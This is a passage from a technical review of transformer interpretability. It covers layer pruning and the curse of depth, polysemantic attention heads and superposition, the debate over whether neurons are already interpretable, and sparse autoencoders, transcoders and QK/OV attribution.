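Men and colleagues ran each model on passages from books, computed the Block Influence of every layer, and deleted the layers with the lowest values. They did not train the models further. The table gives the scores before and after deletion on MMLU, on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description), and on XSum (writing one-sentence summaries of news articles).

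| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama2-13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The models kept an average of between 85% and 92% of their original scores across 13 tests, more than with three other pruning methods. But the two smaller models almost completely lost the ability to summarise. Some damage also showed up in perplexity but not in MMLU scores. In a version of Llama2-7B with compressed weights, deleting 9 of the 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4.

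Men and colleagues also compared Block Influence with other rankings. A measure close to the relative update did nearly as well. Ranking by the length of the stream worked only when the layers with the longest streams were treated as the least important, which amounts to deleting layers from the end of the network. This preserved MMLU scores well but gave comparatively poor perplexity.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted a run of $n$ consecutive layers instead. They computed the angle between the stream entering each possible run and the stream leaving it, and deleted the run with the smallest angle. This accounts for layers whose changes to the stream cancel out within the run. They then fine-tuned the model briefly so that the remaining layers could adapt to the deletion.

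As more layers were deleted, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly constant and then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came with 45–55% of layers deleted in the Llama-2 family, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. By contrast, the loss on ordinary text after fine-tuning rose steadily with every deletion.

Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers, except the last, without measuring anything. Without fine-tuning, this did much worse than choosing layers by angle. With fine-tuning, the two methods did about equally well. The angle thus helps choose which layers to delete when the model won't be fine-tuned, but adds little when it will be.

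The relative measures correctly identify one important deep layer, the last one. Deleting it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4, almost entirely because of the loss of its feed-forward network. Runs of consecutive layers that included the last layer had some of the largest angles in the models that Gromov and colleagues tested.

### Why later layers may contribute less

Exponential growth in the residual stream reduces later layers' influence only if their outputs grow more slowly than the stream. Wenfang Sun and colleagues named this problem in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025). According to the summary in *Void in Language Models* (2025), they argue that pre-norm lets the stream's variance grow so much that deep blocks pass on their input almost unchanged.

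Controlled experiments support this. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models with 12 to 32 layers and the same width and training settings. The deeper models had more variance in their last layer, and their layers were less effective and more redundant. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), standard pre-norm models stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512, though the 512-layer result comes from a single training run.

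Deep layers need not contribute as little as they do in these results. Wenfang Sun and colleagues proposed multiplying the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which limits the growth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that later layers contributed more to the final prediction in models that gained layers during training than in models trained at full depth from the start.

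Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared relative updates with the effect of skipping layers, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B and on ten school mathematics problems. The relative update was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. If the relative update measured importance, skipping a layer in the second half should have mattered much less than skipping one in the first.

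Csordás and colleagues found that the effect of skipping a layer depended on which predictions they examined. To isolate the effect on later tokens, they skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and looked at the predictions after that position. Layers in the second half of the model had little effect on these predictions. But they mattered about as much as layers in the first half when the prediction at the current position was included. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token, whereas the first half prepares information that later positions also use.

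The relative update therefore matched one kind of importance but didn't predict the other. Two details limit this conclusion. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all positions and problems, so a layer that matters greatly for one token scores as high as one that matters for every token. And a layer can influence later positions only through attention in the layers above it, so the last layer can't influence them at all. Some decline towards the end is therefore unavoidable, but this doesn't explain a sharp drop in the middle.

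The pattern also differs between models. Relative updates were more stable across depth in the Qwen 3 family, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers contributed less than the late ones. However, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes underuse their depth, including models trained for long reasoning. It also says the field needs more robust measures of effective depth.

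### Do deep layers do little, or was the test easy?

The best way to separate these explanations is to ask the same questions in different ways. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When the models had to write out their answers, removing a middle or deep layer also reduced accuracy substantially. The questions were the same, so the deep layers had seemed unimportant largely because of the scoring method. Some of the written answers may have failed because of their format rather than their content, but a usable model has to get the format right too.

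Comparing probabilities is an easier test than writing an answer because the correct option only has to score higher than a few alternatives. In Llama 3.1 70B, the most likely next tokens begin to match the model's final choices from about the middle of the network, so the ranking may be correct before the later layers refine it. Writing an answer requires a good choice at every token, so errors can accumulate. If the chance of a serious error rises from 0.1% to 1% per token, the chance of writing 200 tokens without one falls from 82% to 13%.

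Accumulating errors can't be the whole explanation. Gromov and colleagues had their pruned Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed nearly flat over a range of deletions. The experiments removed different layers, which may be why this result seems to contradict that of Song and colleagues. Gromov and colleagues deleted a run of layers chosen for its small angle from an 80-layer model, while Song and colleagues removed each layer in turn from much smaller models, including layers that pruning by similarity would have kept. The intact Llama-2-70B also had less accuracy to lose in this test, since it scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

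A layer's importance also depends on the task. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered accuracy on school mathematics. In Qwen3-8B, removing a single layer, such as 6, 23 or 35, lowered it considerably, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. When Song and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on looking up a value in a list of pairs, only the first few layers were critical, and removing one of them lowered accuracy by up to 80 points.

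Both teams suggest that shallow layers retrieve knowledge while deeper ones support reasoning. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides some further evidence. In a Qwen and a LLaMA model, activations in the lower layers were similar whether the model answered quickly or reasoned at length, while activations in the higher layers differed more. But this doesn't show which layers the answer depends on.

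The division between knowledge and reasoning is also not clear-cut. When LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics, removing shallow and middle layers caused the largest losses. Gromov and colleagues class HellaSwag as a reasoning task and found that any pruning harmed it. Song and colleagues class it as a knowledge task and found that removing a single middle or late layer hardly harmed it. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the two abilities as ends of a continuum, because most tasks need both.

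Deep layers thus often change the stream less, and many models perform nearly as well on some tasks without several of them. The stronger claim that they are unimportant depends heavily on easy tests. Even a layer that closely resembles its neighbours can be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to their depth, probably because similar layers average out each other's errors. If ten layers each contribute an equally noisy estimate, removing one raises the average squared error by only 11%, so each layer seems dispensable on its own, like a head with a backup. Removing nine makes the error ten times as large.

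## Why describe the computation in features instead of heads?

The measures discussed so far give each head or layer a single score, which is a reasonable summary of a component that does one job. But the score of a head that does several jobs mixes them, and a job shared among several heads may not show up in any of their scores. Many interpretability researchers therefore describe a model's computation in features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input or the computation, for example that the text is in French, that a line is about to end, or that the next word should be a name.

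### More features than dimensions

If a model represents properties in this way, the residual stream $x$ at any position is approximately a weighted sum of features,

$$x \approx \sum_k a_k f_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ (a vector of length 1) and $a_k$ is its strength on this input. Most strengths are zero at any one position, because most properties are absent there. A later component can estimate a feature's strength by taking the dot product of $x$ and $f_k$.

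These estimates are exact if all the directions are perpendicular, but a stream with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more features than that by using directions that are not all perpendicular. For example, three features can share two dimensions by pointing along $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. When only the feature along $(1, 0)$ is present, with strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a component that ignores negative values recovers the correct strengths. When the feature along $(-0.5, 0.87)$ is also present with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their strength.

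Overlap between features does little harm if they rarely occur together. It also does less harm in a larger space, where random directions are closer to perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04.

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated inputs. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), these neurons were a serious obstacle in the first attempt to reverse engineer a whole network, the image classifier InceptionV1. The LessWrong forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms, which people often use interchangeably. Superposition is a hypothesis about how the network stores information, and it is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

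### The argument in four steps

The case for describing attention in features runs as follows:

1. Models represent properties as directions.
2. There are more properties than neurons or heads.
3. One head may therefore do several jobs, and several heads may share one job.
4. A single number per head then averages over unrelated jobs and may miss a shared one.

Researchers have measured many cases in which directions matter. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends to places that don't belong. They gave the model 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

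The head's matrices create this pattern. In the residual stream, the average cosine similarity between a country and its own cities is 0.17. After subtracting the average query and key, the similarity between the country's query and those cities' keys is −0.47, so the head gives those cities low scores. For cities in other countries, the similarity is close to zero.

The same head also shows why tokens can be a poor guide to what a head responds to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features about Zambia to the position of that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the 51 other African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27. So the mismatch between countries explains part of the attention, but evidently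 not all of it.

Researchers assume, but have not shown, that directions capture everything a model represents. The number of features is also uncertain. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and text surely has more than 144 properties that help predict the next word. It is less obvious that the model uses more than 36,864 properties, which is how many neurons it has. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, but that is not how many the model contains, because researchers choose a dictionary's size before training it, and its features may partly reflect the data.

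When a head does several jobs, a single importance score combines them. Suppose a head helps with years, which make up 0.1% of tokens, and with long words, which make up 10%. If removing it raises the loss by 3 on years and by 0.1 on long words, the average increase is $0.003 + 0.01 = 0.013$. Long words account for most of this score, although removing the head raises the loss thirty times as much on a year as on a long word.

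A job that several heads share can be hard to detect from each head's norm or by removing one head. Suppose four heads each write a vector of length 5 for their main jobs and, at right angles to it, a vector of length 0.5 that favours "John". The small vector increases each head's norm only from 5 to 5.02. If the four small vectors point the same way and together raise the logit of "John" by 2, they multiply its odds by more than seven. Removing one head would lower the logit by only 0.5. No one has shown that heads in language models share jobs in a way that is this hard to detect, but there is good evidence that a single head can do several jobs.

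### A head with three jobs

Earlier work had identified a head in one of Claude Haiku 3.5's early layers that helps track line width, the number of characters since the last line break. The head attends from one newline to a previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it does two other things on ordinary text. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two parts, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

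The head may not do a separate job for each of the three kinds of token, because different tokens can produce similar vectors inside it. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the pairs of tokens for which the head wrote the longest vectors, and applied PCA separately to the head's queries, keys and outputs for these pairs. In all three cases, the years, words and newlines formed separate clusters along the first few directions. The researchers had labelled the pairs by simple rules about the tokens, so the labels did not depend on the PCA.

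The researchers used the output norm as a first filter, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for measures of size. This filter would exclude any job for which the head writes only short vectors. The three jobs did account for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

PCA can show differences between vectors that don't affect the attention scores, and it can leave out the only directions that separate the jobs. Luger and colleagues therefore use it to generate hypotheses. They have not yet done a stronger test, which would be to construct three heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original head's output.

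Knowing that a head has a job also doesn't tell us everything about that job. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not noticed this cutoff in the attention patterns or the features.

### A head whose many jobs may be one

Earlier work had found that another head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. But none of the ordinary texts on which the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. PCA didn't clarify what the head was doing on these texts, because its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

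Luger and colleagues then used QK and OV attribution, which break a head's attention score and output into contributions from features. In multiple-choice questions, a feature for being about to answer matched a feature for the correct answer. The head also worked in a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers, where entirely different features were active. In each case, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it when the model was about to produce something that matched.

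The head could still have been doing many separate jobs that happened to look similar. To check, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, often outside multiple-choice questions, although they were nearly perpendicular to the original feature in the residual stream.

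A head can treat perpendicular vectors as the same. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but a head that reads only the first coordinate gets 1 from both. The answer-selection head seems to group different signs of relevance in a similar way. By contrast, for the line-width head's task involving years, the closest features were all about years.

Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head does one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on all the others. The case still shows that a head's importance on one kind of test can mislead us about what it does. Many pruning studies judge models by multiple-choice questions, which are only a small part of what this head handles.

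### Polysemantic heads without superposition

A neuron can write to the residual stream along only one line, because its activation multiplies a fixed row of the output matrix. Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars and writes $(1, 1)$ for both. This vector doesn't distinguish a cat from a car. If a second neuron writes $(1, -1)$ for cats and a third writes $(-1, 1)$ for cars, the sum is $(2, 0)$ for a cat and $(0, 2)$ for a car, so later components can distinguish them. The distinction depends on a combination of neurons, and Luger and colleagues regard this as superposition by definition.

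An attention head doesn't have this limitation. In GPT-2 small, a head's OV product has rank up to 64, so the head can write in up to 64 independent directions. For example, it could write $(1, 0)$ when it links the parts of a year and $(0, 1)$ when it links the parts of a word. Later components could distinguish these two jobs from this head's output alone, so the head would be polysemantic without its jobs being in superposition.

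Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head is of this kind. The difference matters for measuring size. If a head's jobs occupy perpendicular directions, a researcher can measure the output for each job separately. An average norm would still mix the jobs, but that one head would contain the information needed to separate them. If jobs are in superposition across heads, measuring one head at a time may not be enough to separate them.

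### No confirmed case of attention superposition

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that some jobs are spread across several heads and can't be seen by studying one head at a time. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs, but write that "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". One convincing example would be a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are studied together. Another would be a feature that many heads carry weakly, while each head's strong activations suggest a different, understandable job.

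Heads can work together without being in attention superposition. Several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 together determine where to break a line, but Luger and colleagues don't count them as an example because each one is interpretable by itself. By the same standard, the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small don't count either, since studying a single name mover is enough to see that it copies names. Researchers have built small artificial models that produce forms of attention superposition, but it isn't clear whether it also occurs in trained language models.

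Researchers also haven't agreed on a unit to replace the head. For feed-forward layers, they can train sparse networks whose features reproduce much of a layer's computation. Luger and colleagues say no one knows how to do the equivalent for attention. They expect the right unit to resemble a head, with the line-width head splitting into three units and the answer-selection head perhaps remaining one. Some units might need only two to six internal dimensions, and others nearly as many as a whole head. For now, feature-based descriptions of attention mostly cover what heads read from and write to the residual stream.

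### The claim that neurons are already clean

The case for features rests heavily on polysemantic neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped make that case, but in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence. He believes that most neurons have one main job, and that researchers can study them directly without first training a second network to separate their features.

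Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the older interpretation that these two features have nothing in common. Cammarata says that both contain a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. These further cases matter because almost any two things have something in common, so an explanation should also predict what else the neuron responds to. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their shared feature.

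Cammarata attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

He also blames poor architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. In an older experiment, described in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, changing a language model's activation function raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, although the change may also have hidden other features. Both results show that architecture affects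 how easy neurons are to interpret, but they don't by themselves rule out superposition in the original networks.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. IBTimes UK gives his estimates:

| Result of the audit | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| one main job | about 90% |
| two related jobs | about 7% |
| not yet understood | 2–4% |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron's activation can have either sign, and a negative activation adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. Counting poles separately makes sense if the two sides do different things, but a neuron with a different, unrelated function on each side then counts as two single-function poles. The share of whole neurons with a single function could therefore be lower than 90%.

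The figure is also hard to compare with earlier ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about two percentage points, so most of the difference must come from better tools or a different standard. The 2023 project counted a neuron as interpretable only if a short explanation predicted its activations well, which is a more demanding test than having one main meaning. The blog thezvi likewise cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

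Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had studied self-repair with Rushing, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata argues that several meanings in one neuron should count as a single group because they are similar within the network.

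Nanda's other objection would remain even if they agreed on a definition. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that explaining part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. Auditing the main functions provides little protection against this, because a rare function could be the one that matters.

### Later evidence on neurons

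Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It describes neurons as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues group each neuron's circuits into modes, and find that some neurons have one mode, some have mostly one, and others have several. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They test written descriptions of a neuron by using them to simulate its activations and to construct inputs for it, which is a stricter test than finding a common theme among examples. Cammarata is one of the paper's five contributors, so the paper isn't an independent check.

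Two studies from outside Goodfire support parts of his argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation in feed-forward neurons can be as sparse as describing it with sparse autoencoders, the networks most often used to find features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

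Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This result concerns what a neuron contributes on a particular input, so the same neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be readable in individual neurons and still be spread across many of them.

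### What clean neurons would mean for heads

All this evidence concerns feed-forward neurons and doesn't transfer directly to attention heads. GPT-2 small has 256 times as many neurons as heads, so a model could have enough neurons for most of them to have one main job while its heads still have to do several. A neuron also writes along a fixed line, which is why Shone and Dunlap can describe its contribution so simply, whereas a head's output can point in many directions. The audit's findings about neurons don't change the fact that the line-width head has three jobs.

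Cammarata's looser standard would make even that count debatable. Linking "776" to "1" and "ability" to "interpret" could both be part of one job, joining the pieces of something the tokenizer has split. The newline job doesn't fit this description as easily. The PCA clusters show that the head's vectors differ between the three cases, but not how much two jobs must have in common to count as one.

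If Cammarata is right, however, the case for attention superposition is weaker, because much of it relies on an analogy with neurons and no one has yet confirmed an example in heads. Researchers would have less reason to assume that functions are spread across many heads, and more reason to study individual heads.

The residual stream would still have superposition even if each neuron represented a single property. The 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small all write to a stream with 768 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. If even a tenth of them represented distinct properties, the stream would have to hold nearly five times as many features as it has dimensions. A head would still read a mixture of overlapping features, and finding out what it responds to would still require separating them.

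If a neuron has one main job, its activation mostly measures that job, so averaging over unrelated jobs would be less of a problem when ranking neurons. Later layers could still cancel or not use the neuron's output. For heads such as the line-width head, one norm would still mix several jobs, and a researcher would need to know which features the head reads and writes to measure those jobs separately.

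## How are features read from the activations of a single head or layer?

Researchers usually find the features that a head or layer reads and writes by training a second network on the model's activations. The most common choice is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE consists of an encoder, which estimates the strength $s_k$ of each feature, and a decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction $f_k$ by its strength and adds up the results:

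$$s_k = \max(0,\; x \cdot e_k + c_k), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_k s_k f_k.$$

Training adjusts $e_k$, $c_k$, $f_k$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k s_k.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active on any one input. Each direction $f_k$ has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, making the directions longer and the strengths proportionally smaller would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Similarly, scaling up a head's value matrix and scaling down its output matrix by the same factor leaves the head's output unchanged.

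The three features that share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees show one source of error. If the encoder takes dot products, it gives two features that are present together half their true strength each, so the reconstruction is half as long as the original vector. Training can find better encoder weights, but some error almost always remains.

The objective also favours large features. If a feature of strength $s$ is perpendicular to all the others on some input, the objective is lowest when the SAE assigns it a strength of $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gets 0.8, and one of strength 0.15 gets zero, even if later layers depend on it heavily. Many newer SAEs have no penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each position. This avoids the shrinkage but still selects features by size.

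An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how a layer computed it. For MLP layers, researchers also use transcoders, which have the same structure as SAEs but predict the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) explains that a transcoder feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

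Transcoders seem to provide this extra information without losing accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures on the MLPs of an image generator. With equal numbers of active features, the transcoders' errors were similar to or slightly smaller than the SAEs' in all six comparisons. There is more disagreement about whether transcoder features are a better unit than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons, which would fit Cammarata's view that most neurons have one main function.

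### Features in an attention layer's output

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, concatenated the outputs of all the heads in a layer, before multiplication by the output matrix, and trained an SAE on the resulting vector. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 12 × 64 = 768 entries. They trained one SAE per layer instead of one per head so that it could also find features that several heads write together.

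On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at a position, depending on the layer. To test the reconstructions, Kissane and colleagues inserted them into the running model in place of the original vectors and compared the loss with the loss under zero ablation. For example, if the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.5 under zero ablation and 3.1 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 80% of the loss. In GPT-2 small, the SAEs recovered between 76% and 99%. These percentages may overstate the quality of the reconstructions, because zero ablation can do damage beyond removing information. They also inspected 30 features per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable on average. A single SAE for the larger Gemma-2B did somewhat worse. It needed 90 active features to recover 75%, and 66% of the features seemed interpretable.

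To find out which heads write a feature, Kissane and colleagues cut its direction into one slice per head. In GPT-2 small, this gives 12 slices of 64 numbers. With $f^{(h)}$ for the slice of head $h$, the head's share of the feature is

$$\frac{\|f^{(h)}\|}{\sum_{h'} \|f^{(h')}\|}.$$

If one slice has norm 0.96, another 0.28 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 77% and the second's is 23%.

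The norm of a slice measures how much of one feature a head carries when the feature is active. It doesn't measure the head's overall importance, because it doesn't depend on how often the feature is active or on whether later components use it.

The share also depends on how the value matrices are scaled, because the SAE reads the vectors before the output matrix is applied. Suppose two heads each have a share of 50%. Multiplying the first head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 leaves the model's function unchanged. But a newly trained SAE that found the same feature would give the first head a share of 91% and the second 9%. Multiplying each slice by its head's output matrix before taking the norm would remove this dependence.

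Kissane and colleagues also attribute features to heads in a second way, which depends on the input. Apart from a constant, the encoder's estimate of a feature is a sum over heads, $\sum_h z_h \cdot e^{(h)}$, where $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $e^{(h)}$ is its slice of the encoder vector. The terms of this sum show which heads activated the feature on a particular text, where even a head with a large decoder slice may contribute nothing.

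### What the features revealed in GPT-2 small

For each of the 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features in which the head had the largest share. In layers 0 to 3, most of these features concerned single tokens, pairs of tokens and other syntax. The features were more abstract in the middle layers and mostly syntactic again in the last layer. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, about 90%, seemed to perform at least two different tasks.

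This count relies on human judgement about which features are related, and ten features are a small sample. But the researchers confirmed one case without an SAE. The features of one head in layer 10 suggested that it both copied digits from earlier in the text and completed web addresses. The researchers built a dataset for each task and ablated the layer's heads one at a time. Ablating this head had the largest effect on the loss on both datasets.

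Features also revealed a difference between the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, which had seemed redundant. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends to "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. The features of one head suggested that it responds mainly when at least two tokens before "B" have been repeated. On random repeated tokens, its average attention to "B" rose from less than 0.3 to more than 0.7 as the repeated part became longer. The other head's attention was already 0.7 with a short repetition, so tests with long repetitions alone would have made the two heads look interchangeable. In ordinary text, replacing one of the repeated tokens reduced the first head's attention to "B" from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's remained at 0.43.

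The SAEs also helped explain part of the circuit that produces "John". Earlier heads send the name movers the position where the repeated name "Mary" first appeared, but how they represent this position was unknown. Kissane and colleagues ablated the features in layer 5 one at a time and found three that noticeably affected the answer. These features respond to a repeated name according to whether it first came before or after an "and", as in "Mary and John".

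They then tested this idea without SAEs, by replacing the outputs of the attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. Changing both names and adding filler text in two places preserved 93% of the difference between the two names' logits, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. (Both figures are relative to zero ablation of the same outputs.)

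### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Features in a head's output don't explain why the head attended to one token and not another. QK attribution addresses this by breaking the attention score into features. Suppose an SAE trained on the residual stream writes the vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_k s_k(x_i)\, f_k + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ contains the constant vector $b$ and the reconstruction error. The head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Substituting the sum for both vectors and multiplying out gives

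$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} s_k(x_i)\, s_l(x_j)\, \frac{f_k W_Q W_K^{\top} f_l^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + \text{terms with } \varepsilon_i \text{ or } \varepsilon_j.$$

Each term of the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position that receives attention. The last factor depends only on the weights.

OV attribution does the same for the output. If $u$ is the direction of a feature that the head may write, the contribution from position $j$ in that direction is

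$$a_{ij} \sum_l s_l(x_j)\, f_l W_V W_O u^{\top} + \text{a term with } \varepsilon_j.$$

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) used these sums to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended with "Aunt Mary", which the model continued with "Sue". The score for attending to "Sue" was raised by pairing features for "Mary" with features for the token after "Mary", and by pairing features for the name of an aunt or uncle with each other. Pairs that crossed these two groups contributed little. With invented numbers, a first pair with strengths 2 and 3 and a weight factor of 0.5, and a second with strengths 1 and 1 and a factor of 1, give a score of $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 4$.

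Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size, but a large term isn't necessarily important. If a pair of features adds 5 to the score of every position, the softmax removes its effect. A small term that favours only one position may change the attention more. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains each score separately and doesn't automatically identify important competition between positions.

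They therefore also tested the features by changing them. In a prompt about "Aunt Sally" that ended with "Aunt", they removed the features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the earlier "Sally", but only from the vectors that certain heads use to compute their keys. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

To choose these heads, the researchers computed head loadings. For a link from a feature $f$ at position $j$ to a feature $u$ at position $i$, a head's loading is its term in the OV sum multiplied by the strength of $u$. The loading measures only what the head carries from one chosen feature to another, whereas an output norm includes everything the head writes. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, but on fewer than half as many when they kept the attention of all other heads fixed. They suspect the difference comes from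 the Hydra effect, in which later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending.

Many heads can also share a link between features without any intervention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared an ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further to make its attention sparse. On average, 90% of the attention-based links between features involved 3.4 times as many heads in the ordinary model as in the sparse one. The number of heads that share a link therefore depends partly on training.

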